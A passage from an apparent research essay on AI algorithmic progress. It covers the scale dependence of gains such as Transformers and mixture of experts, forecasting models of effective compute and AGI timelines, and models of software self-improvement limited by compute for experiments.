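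The second change whose value grew with compute was Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. This wasted little compute at the scales they had tested, but more as training runs grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from Chinchilla's balance using the scaling laws. They had to assume that developers followed the old advice and then switched, although nobody knows how many did.

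### Extending the lines to large models

The lines give Transformers a 77-fold advantage over LSTMs when extended to the compute that notable models used in 2017, slightly more than the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attributed to the switch. By 2023, the switch to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction multiplies that by another 3.7. Everything else adds a factor of about 2.6, mostly from mixture of experts, which Gundlach and colleagues put at twofold based on other studies. The total gain is 3,360-fold, and Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

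This resembles Yudkowsky's picture of progress through a few deep insights, but the gain from those insights rose from under a hundredfold to over a thousandfold only because companies bought far more chips.

An earlier version of the paper gave much higher totals of 6,930-fold by 2023 and 21,400-fold for 2017 to 2025. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published with the ICML conference still has the 2023 figure. Both totals cover the same innovations, but the 2025 total is three times the 2023 one because two more years of growth in compute made those innovations more valuable. The 2023 estimate then fell by half after the researchers extended their LSTM runs from 11.2 to 20.5 million parameters, a small step compared with the distance they were extrapolating.

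The rate of progress also depends on the older algorithm used for comparison. If each mixture-of-experts Transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last, efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. But it stays constant relative to ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use every parameter for every token, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the experts as a fixed twofold gain. A forecaster could correctly predict that efficiency relative to LSTMs will keep rising, and still be wrong to expect any improvement on the models that companies already have.

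### Objections to the extrapolation

The largest training runs in these experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the early LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. Epoch AI describes extending the lines to 10²³ FLOP as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Lines that are straight over the tested range may bend beyond it, and the difference between the two slopes may change with scale.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slopes. Similarly, researchers long thought a simple optimiser called SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

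The experiments covered only a handful of innovations, none of them involving training data or post-training. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale dependence. So there is good evidence that Transformers gain more from extra compute than LSTMs do, at least over the range tested, but the 88% figure could be far off.

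### Mixture-of-experts models

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that the paper may understate scale dependence, because the gain from mixture of experts is probably larger than twofold and grows with compute.

The best evidence comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3% of its experts for each token, the study's fitted formula implies a compute advantage over dense models of just under three times at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The advantage grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute and passes seven times at 10²² FLOP. The researchers checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One had 17.5 billion parameters but used only 0.85 billion per token, and it did slightly better than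 a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, which needed over seven times the compute.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) estimates the advantage at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40-fold at 10²⁵. The second figure is another long extrapolation, since the largest model in the study had 3.7 billion parameters. The two studies' estimates of the gain differ widely, but in both the gain grows with compute.

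In 2022 Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that dense models would overtake mixtures of experts at large sizes. Krajewski and colleagues trace this to training every model on the same 130 billion tokens. A mixture of experts needs more text before its extra parameters help, so holding the text fixed put the largest ones at a disadvantage. A commenter on *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post about Gundlach and colleagues' paper, gives figures from another study. Using one expert in eight cuts compute by a factor of 3 but requires three times as many tokens per active parameter. With one expert in 32, both factors rise to six. The method therefore relies on a large supply of text as well as large training runs.

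The best design also changes with size. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, finds that larger models should use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. It is less clear whether experts make the line steeper or only move it. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) works out from theory that in some cases adding experts mainly moves it.

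### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

If much of the measured progress came from growing compute, algorithms must have improved more slowly for anyone whose compute stayed the same. Forethought estimated the difference from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. The 21,400-fold gain in efficiency between 2017 and 2025 is a doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who used 10¹⁸ FLOP for every training run in that period, efficiency rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months.

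The 13-month figure is rough. The same version of the paper gives a gain of only 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would mean doubling about every two years. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Without it, the smaller changes give a 2.6-fold gain over the same eight years, which is a doubling time of almost six years. Each of these figures applies to one amount of compute, so a developer who always spent 10²² FLOP would have seen faster progress.

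All of this concerns pretraining loss. Forethought suspects that post-training also depends on scale, partly because, as Millidge also noted, reinforcement learning works only once a model can sometimes solve the problems. Epoch AI mentions work by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curve. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reasoning training, but nobody has measured how the gain from it varies over a wide range of compute.

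### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 seems to show that a company can make up for scarce hardware with better algorithms. US export controls limited the chips its developers could buy, yet the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes performance comparable to that of leading closed models after 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, about 11 times as many.

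Most of the saving probably came from mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters, about 11 times as many, which matches the ratio of hours. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, so the difference in active parameters is enough to explain the difference in hours.

But this was not a small training run. With 14.8 trillion tokens, it took

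6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about ten times as much as GPT-3. By Tian and colleagues' formula, a developer with 10¹⁸ FLOP would have gained less than threefold from the same kind of design. DeepSeek had also tried out the architecture on an earlier large model, DeepSeek-V2. The company had less hardware than its American rivals, but it had enough for these methods to work well.

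Josephson argues that this is typical, and that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale. One of them compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens. It belongs to a family of memory-saving techniques that began in 2019 with multi-query attention. Researchers at first tested multi-query attention mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the study behind Josephson's essay, tested several improvements on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Those it classes as compute-dependent did nothing or made the model slightly worse. Three others that help at every size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold.

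The test supports Josephson's argument less than it appears to. The team did not try mixture of experts and tested only one size of model. Techniques that save memory might also show little benefit in a test that counts only FLOP and loss, even on a very large model, because they help by letting developers run models that would otherwise not fit on their chips. That benefit depends on scale in a different way from a steeper line.

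### What scale dependence implies for future gains

We should therefore expect less from algorithms if compute stops growing. Forethought gives the example of a proposed international agreement that would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After five years, a run at the limit would then match one that used 243 times as much compute today. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the multiple would be only about 25. At that slower rate, the limit would hold back AI for longer than its supporters expect, and they would have less reason to restrict research on algorithms as well.

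Scale dependence could also raise expectations for algorithmic progress. If most past progress came from two changes, the record is too short to predict when the next one will come or how large it will be. One commenter on the forum post thought the figures made rapid self-improvement on fixed hardware unlikely, while another responded to the same figures by asking what might happen after a third such change. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes new improvements worth having, including some that would have been useless before. Researchers with 10³² FLOP might then find many more improvements than researchers with 10²⁷, even if their hardware never grew again.

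A lot depends on whether researchers need large amounts of compute to discover a better algorithm or only to get the full benefit from it. According to the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, the Transformer was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so a small experiment could have shown that it was better. On Forethought's reading, the Chinchilla correction gave almost no benefit at 10²⁰ FLOP, and researchers would have had trouble noticing it in small models.

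Tom Davidson, who helped develop the idea of compute-equivalent gain, argues that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the largest training runs have become too expensive for all but a few companies. Josephson replies that leading laboratories now call an experiment small when it uses hundreds of H100s. A laboratory with that much hardware could still run many experiments larger than the ones that produced the Transformer, even if its hardware stopped growing today.

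## How forecasts combine the three ingredients

A slowdown in compute would matter a great deal to forecasters, because their standard formula multiplies compute by software progress. Tom Davidson set the formula out in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in hardware per dollar × software progress

Forecasts multiply the yearly growth in spending, hardware per dollar and software progress to get the yearly growth in effective compute. Spending is what a developer pays for the compute in its largest training run, hardware per dollar is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and software progress is the compute-equivalent gain. If spending grows 2.73-fold a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as many FLOP each year, training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If better software also triples the value of each FLOP every year, effective compute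 grows 12.3-fold a year.

Stored knowledge has no separate term in the forecasting models, which either include it as a data requirement, count it as part of software progress, or leave it out.

### A worked forecast

The time it takes to reach a target is

years = log(effective compute required ÷ effective compute now) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The table applies this to a million-fold rise in effective compute. The rates are illustrations, not predictions.

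| Assumption | Compute per year | Software per year | Effective compute per year | Years for a million-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep growing | 4.1-fold | 3-fold | 12.3-fold | 5.5 |
| Spending stops growing | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 9.2 |
| Spending stops growing and software slows | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.85-fold | 13.2 |

The bottom row shows what could happen if some software gains depended on ever larger training runs. A forecaster who treats the two rates as independent would expect the middle row's date, which would be four years too early. The date also depends on when the slowdown comes. If the top row's rates lasted for three years before falling to those in the bottom row, the whole rise would take nine years.

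The amount of computation a dollar buys can also fall for a while. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) says that computing became about 30% cheaper each year over the past decade, but that the cost of renting an H100 rose by 50% between December 2025 and July 2026. A dollar spent renting H100s in July therefore bought a third less computation than in December. Wiblin attributes the rise to AI becoming useful faster than factories could make chips.

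The formula describes how fast effective compute grows, but not what an AI can do with it. To predict when AI will gain a particular ability, forecasters also have to estimate how much effective compute that ability requires.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, based this estimate on the human brain. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of the estimates, Cotra calculated the compute needed to train such a model as

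training FLOP = F × H × KPᵅ

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes the model to process as much information as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. The last term is the number of these stretches that training requires, which rises with P, the number of parameters, at a rate set by the constants K and α.

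A model learning to answer customers' calls can often find out within seconds whether a reply made sense, so H is short. If a skill's results take years to appear, H could be years. Cotra considered any value from one second to several years plausible, and called H the biggest source of uncertainty.

Stored knowledge enters the formula as a data requirement, because H × KPᵅ is the total experience the model needs. If F is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, a training run of 10³² FLOP would give the model 10¹⁶ seconds of experience, or roughly 300 million years. The formula includes the compute needed to process this experience, but not the work of collecting it.

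Epoch AI's summary of the report lists six estimates, or anchors, and the weight Cotra gave each one. They assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes by the age of 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, seconds to minutes of experience per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
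| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, minutes to days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, days to decades per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The other 10% allowed for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford these amounts. She assumed that spending would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of compute would halve every two and a half years, and algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. From 2025, effective compute would therefore grow by a factor of 2.4 to 2.6 a year. Her median date for transformative AI was 2052, and she put the chance of it arriving before 2030 at 8%.

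### What Cotra got right and wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander compared the forecast with actual events. Cotra was close on both spending and the price of compute, and so largely foresaw the boom in data centres. But Cotra expected software to improve by about 30% a year, while Alexander puts the actual improvement at 200%, a tripling. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with a forecast of 3.6-fold. Software accounts for about three-quarters of that error on a logarithmic scale.

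Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, where progress was 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment explains less than a third of the error in the software rate.

The threefold rate is an estimate with a very wide range, so Alexander's comparison is less exact than it looks. The rate determines both how far AI has come since 2020 and how fast it is progressing now. The figures from Mohri and colleagues imply that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If software has improved threefold a year for six years, such a run is equivalent to one using 3.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If software has improved tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best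 guess, the equivalent is 5 × 10³² FLOP.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer would reach the medium-horizon anchor in about four years at the lower rate of software progress and in about one year at the higher rate. At either rate, training runs have already passed the lifetime anchor, but AI has not had an effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. So that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected, unless AI's effects are delayed.

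The other anchors are harder to check. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the shortest horizon is already ruled out, because models can do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving on to tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is not the length of a task. She expected a model to learn to handle a call lasting several minutes from feedback on much shorter stretches of it. Alexander also points out that the anchors hardly affect the date, because the high and low ones roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives almost the same forecast.

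*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part, and that Cotra got it "seriously wrong". We can't settle this until someone builds human-level AI. Yudkowsky had objected more broadly that a new kind of algorithm would make the whole calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such algorithm has appeared, although reasoning models sped up progress on long tasks.

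The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn made a more practical criticism. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price of compute and for algorithmic progress. Giving each a range would have shown how much the date depended on the software rate, and would have made an early date look less unlikely.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute required but modelled how AI would change the economy on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defines AGI as AI that could readily do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. An intermediate milestone is AI that could readily do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The "effective FLOP gap" is the extra effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100%. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but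 anything from ten to 100 million seemed plausible.

Davidson first worked out how long crossing the gap would take without any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run would initially grow about fivefold a year. Growth would slow to 2.5-fold a year once that run used such a large share of the world's AI chips that developers could no longer increase it. The average was about 3.2-fold a year, so crossing the gap would take eight years. At the 12.3-fold rate in the worked forecast, it would take 3.7 years.

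The full model also includes AI's effect on research and investment, which shortened the best-guess crossing to five years. When Davidson ran the model many times with different assumptions, the median crossing took about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's method gave with the same compute requirements.

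Davidson's report lists "data/environments" among the things its model leaves out, so stored knowledge has no separate role. (Environments are the tasks and simulated settings in which an AI system practises.) The model also assumes that some amount of compute would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that new algorithms only reduce that amount. If AGI depends on knowledge that nobody had in 2020, perhaps no amount of compute would have been enough.

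In 2025, John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates and a lower compute requirement, which moved the date for AGI from 2040, in the version he started from, to 2030. Correcting the growth rates alone moved it to late 2034. Roughly half of the revision came from the compute requirement, which Crox cut from 10³⁶ to about 2 × 10³² FLOP of training compute for full automation, because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the work in AI research. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, presents the 2030 date as the result of correcting the growth rates, so the effect of the compute requirement gives some support to his critic.

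The new growth rates also added stored knowledge to the model, because Epoch AI's figure for software progress includes gains from better data. Forecasters who use this rate assume that developers will keep finding better data as fast as they have in recent years.

### *AI 2027* and its successors

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published in April 2025. In it, AI fully automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The forecast behind it relied on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a human professional takes to do the coding tasks that the model completes half the time. The group extended the trend in time horizons to the point where an AI could replace a company's programmers, adjusting for changes in compute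 and for AI's help with research.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025 and found that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Most measures of compute were on pace.

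At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65% figure depends on how the results are averaged. Counting all fifteen predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute.

By then the group had a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). It starts from METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder", an AI that could do all of a company's coding, would need. It then simulates when the leading developer will have that much. The new date for coding automation was around 2032, while the old model's medians had been 2027 and 2028. The group had lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and this correction, rather than new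 evidence, accounted for most of the difference.

METR's trend has since become hard to use, because the best models can do nearly all of its tasks. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added estimates based on company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 in August 2026, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

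The answer depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody can measure well. Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold speed-up, but a METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

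Lifland and colleagues now put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. They dropped some of the 2025 predictions from the comparison, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up. In the scenario, the leading company's annualised revenue reaches $55 billion in 2026, and Wiblin reports that Anthropic's had already reached $47 billion in May. But the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026 in the scenario, and the group sees no sign of this. With Brendan Halstead's settings, the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. He thinks this is too confident and lowers it to 60%.

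Both the 2025 model and the 2026 update include stored knowledge in the software term, because the group assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland doubts that this assumption will hold. In December 2025, he moved his median forecast for coding automation from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

### Forecasts with knowledge as a separate ingredient

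A single adjustment of this kind delays every ability by the same amount. If knowledge is a separate stock, the delay in each field depends on how quickly that field can produce more knowledge.

Suppose that to match the best experts in any field, an AI needs a million times its current effective compute and a hundred times its current knowledge of that field. Suppose too that neither can make up for a shortage of the other. If effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, the AI would have enough for every field in 5.5 years. The table uses invented growth rates to show when it would have enough knowledge.

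| Field | Source of new knowledge | Growth per year | Years to a hundredfold stock | Years until the AI has both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Models write proofs and a program checks them | 12.3-fold | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Office work | Companies record people doing their jobs | 2-fold | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Medicine | Doctors run trials on patients | 1.1-fold | 48 | 48 |

Cotra's formula treats slow feedback as a need for more compute. If each lesson in a field takes a thousand times as much experience, the formula requires a thousand times as much compute, which takes only another 2.8 years if compute grows 12.3-fold a year. That would be right if a computer could simulate the experience, but if the AI has to wait for patients to recover, extra compute can't make them recover faster.

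The 48-year estimate for medicine is probably too pessimistic, because a better algorithm can learn more from each trial. If the amount an AI learns from the same results doubled every year, the useful stock of medical knowledge would grow 2.2-fold a year and reach the target in under six years. AI might also pick more promising treatments to test, or predict some results without a trial. A forecast for medicine therefore depends on how fast AI's use of data improves, which the standard formula doesn't separate from other software progress.

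Progress so far is uneven in roughly the way this model predicts. According to Wiblin, METR and others have found that the best predictor of where AI improves fastest is how much feedback a field provides on whether an attempt is working. Coding provides plenty, because a computer can run and test a program. But companies have also put more effort into coding than into any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive, so feedback doesn't explain all of the unevenness.

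### One scale for uneven abilities

The main objection to effective compute is that it puts an AI's abilities on a single scale, although two models at the same point on that scale can be good at different things. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives an example from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's general capabilities index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led 167 to 164 on software engineering. Forecasts of when AI will automate coding and when it will do research mathematics may need different scales.

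Averages can also hide tasks that a model never completes. METR's rule of thumb is that if a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a certain length, it always completes a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Trying again helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes. An employer who wants to replace a whole team can't ignore the tasks the model never completes, even if its average score keeps rising. Wiblin adds that AI agents still struggle with messy work such as running a shop or a café, which involves dealing with staff, suppliers and official paperwork.

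Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had yet done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, though it was very unsure. GPT-4.5 had come out a year earlier, and models had improved a great deal since then. By August, Lifland and colleagues were calling the idea that a single amount of training compute determines capability "increasingly fraught". Their website now shows Epoch AI's index by default, which is easier to check against real models but is still a single scale.

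Forecasters can reply that abilities have mostly risen together. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the index is now rising 15 points a year, so Fable's three-point lead in software engineering equals about two and a half months of progress, which hardly matters in a forecast several years ahead. The reply is convincing for abilities that benchmarks measure well. It is much weaker for the messy work Wiblin describes, because tests of that work are few and rough, and AI could be years behind in it without lowering the index much.

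Davidson's effective FLOP gap allows for such a lag, since it measures how much harder the last tasks are than the first 20%. Davidson's range for the gap runs from a factor of ten to a factor of 100 million. At the 12.3-fold annual rate, crossing it would take 11 months at the low end and more than seven years at the high end.

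## Whether AI could improve quickly with hardware held fixed

More than half of the 12.3-fold yearly growth in these forecasts comes from extra computing power. If the stock of chips stopped growing while software kept improving threefold a year, crossing Davidson's best-guess gap of 10,000 would take over eight years. Some researchers think it could take far less, because AI systems would by then be doing the research themselves. They call this a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up on fixed hardware because AI keeps improving its own software.

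### A model of software that improves itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation:

speed of improvement in A = c × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort and c is a constant. λ determines how much it helps to have more researchers working at once, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always improves software by the same percentage. If β is 1, the same effort always adds the same absolute amount, so the percentage improvement shrinks.

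As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more of them. Once AI can do all of it, R grows with A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting A in place of R and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as r = λ/β, the returns to software research, so growth accelerates when r exceeds 1.

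Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1, that is about 0.89 times as long when r is 1.2, and about 1.19 times as long when r is 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.7 months | 1.1 months | 19 months |
| 1.0 | 3 months | 3 months | 30 months |
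| 0.8 | 3.6 months | 14 months | 6.2 years |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times shorten so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 27 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must stop applying before then.

Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. The bottom row gives a thousandfold gain in about six years, roughly the threefold a year that Ho and colleagues estimated for a period when hardware was growing fast. That result depends heavily on assuming that the first doubling takes three months, about two and a half times as fast as the historical pace. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson expect a large initial jump of this kind, arguing in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a company could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones.

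The feedback is weaker until AI can do all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this period and distinguishes two effects of better software, which lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on one another, so if AI only gets faster at its own share, the tasks left to people will soon limit the pace of research.

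### Estimates of r

When software improves at a steady rate, r equals the number of times its efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If the number of researchers doubled and software efficiency tripled each year, r would be log₂ 3, or about 1.6.

Epoch AI reports published estimates both above and below 1. These estimates are also less independent than they look. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought's follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper, says that both works rely heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024.

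Estimates of r depend on how fast software improved in the past, which is uncertain. Eth and Davidson proposed adjusting r upward because earlier estimates assumed software progress of only threefold a year, which they consider too low. With Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold, the r of 1.6 in the example rises to 3.3. But if progress was only 13% a year, as it could have been under Whitfill's objection, r falls to about 0.2.

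Ho proposes another correction, which lowers the estimates. If much of the past gain came from using a few scale-dependent improvements in ever larger training runs, the estimates count gains from extra chips as gains from research. After weighing the two corrections, Ho thought a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, but still possible. He put the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in one year at about 15%.

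The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, doubts that self-improvement would keep accelerating. He notes that good ideas become harder to find, and cites economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. However, the model already allows for this through β. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so r for chips comes out at around 5. (That figure is too generous, since chipmakers also spent far more on factories and equipment.)

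Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady improvement in performance, for instance at chess. This objection is more serious for the model because A measures how much compute the software saves, not how intelligent it is. Efficiency might rise a thousandfold in 19 months and still make the AI only moderately better at some tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring the feedback in terms of capability. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds them up imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. That is below the threshold, but the researchers think the gain per point has been increasing.

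### Whether experiments need more compute

So far R has stood for the amount of thinking that goes into research. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and small tests can mislead them. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and says many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". If a company has a million AI researchers but enough chips for only ten large experiments a month, most of the researchers' ideas will go untested.

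How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase the compute they use per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, researchers and compute can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

The table shows how much research effort increases if compute stays fixed while the number of equally able researchers grows. It gives compute and researchers equal weight.

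| Number of researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

If σ is 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the implications for self-improvement. If σ is above 1, the condition is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the two ingredients have equal weight, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

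If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, but the ceiling may be very high. In the equal-weight example, the ceiling is twice the starting level when σ is 0.5 and 512 times the starting level when σ is 0.9. A company that could multiply its research effort by several hundred might make enormous progress before a lack of compute limited it.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. Counting raw compute gave a σ of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models gave −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers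 are useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, while a full-scale experiment became more expensive. Companies bought far more compute per employee. This looks like substituting compute for researchers if only the amount of compute mattered, but not if companies needed the extra compute to keep running experiments on ever larger models.

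The data are too poor to choose between these results, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company and year, the ratio reported for OpenAI's 2024 compute. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

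The economist Jakub Growiec includes the dependence on hardware in a general model of production. Hardware is whatever performs physical actions, including machines and human muscle, and software is the instructions, whether from people's minds or computer programs. Production needs both, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. Even if AI replaced all human thinking and cost almost nothing to copy, output would then grow only as fast as the hardware that carries out the instructions. Applied to AI research, this limit resembles Whitfill and Wu's second result. But Growiec assumes the limit, so we can't use his model to estimate how strong it is in AI research.

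Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can repeat last year's experiments with a tenth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's second model this doesn't help, because the same advance makes the company's best models more capable, and testing ideas on those models takes as much compute as before. Which view is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models well below the frontier. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute were a reliable guide, the company could run a thousand times as many. But that would raise the pace of research only once. To keep compute from becoming a bottleneck again, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

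### Choosing better experiments

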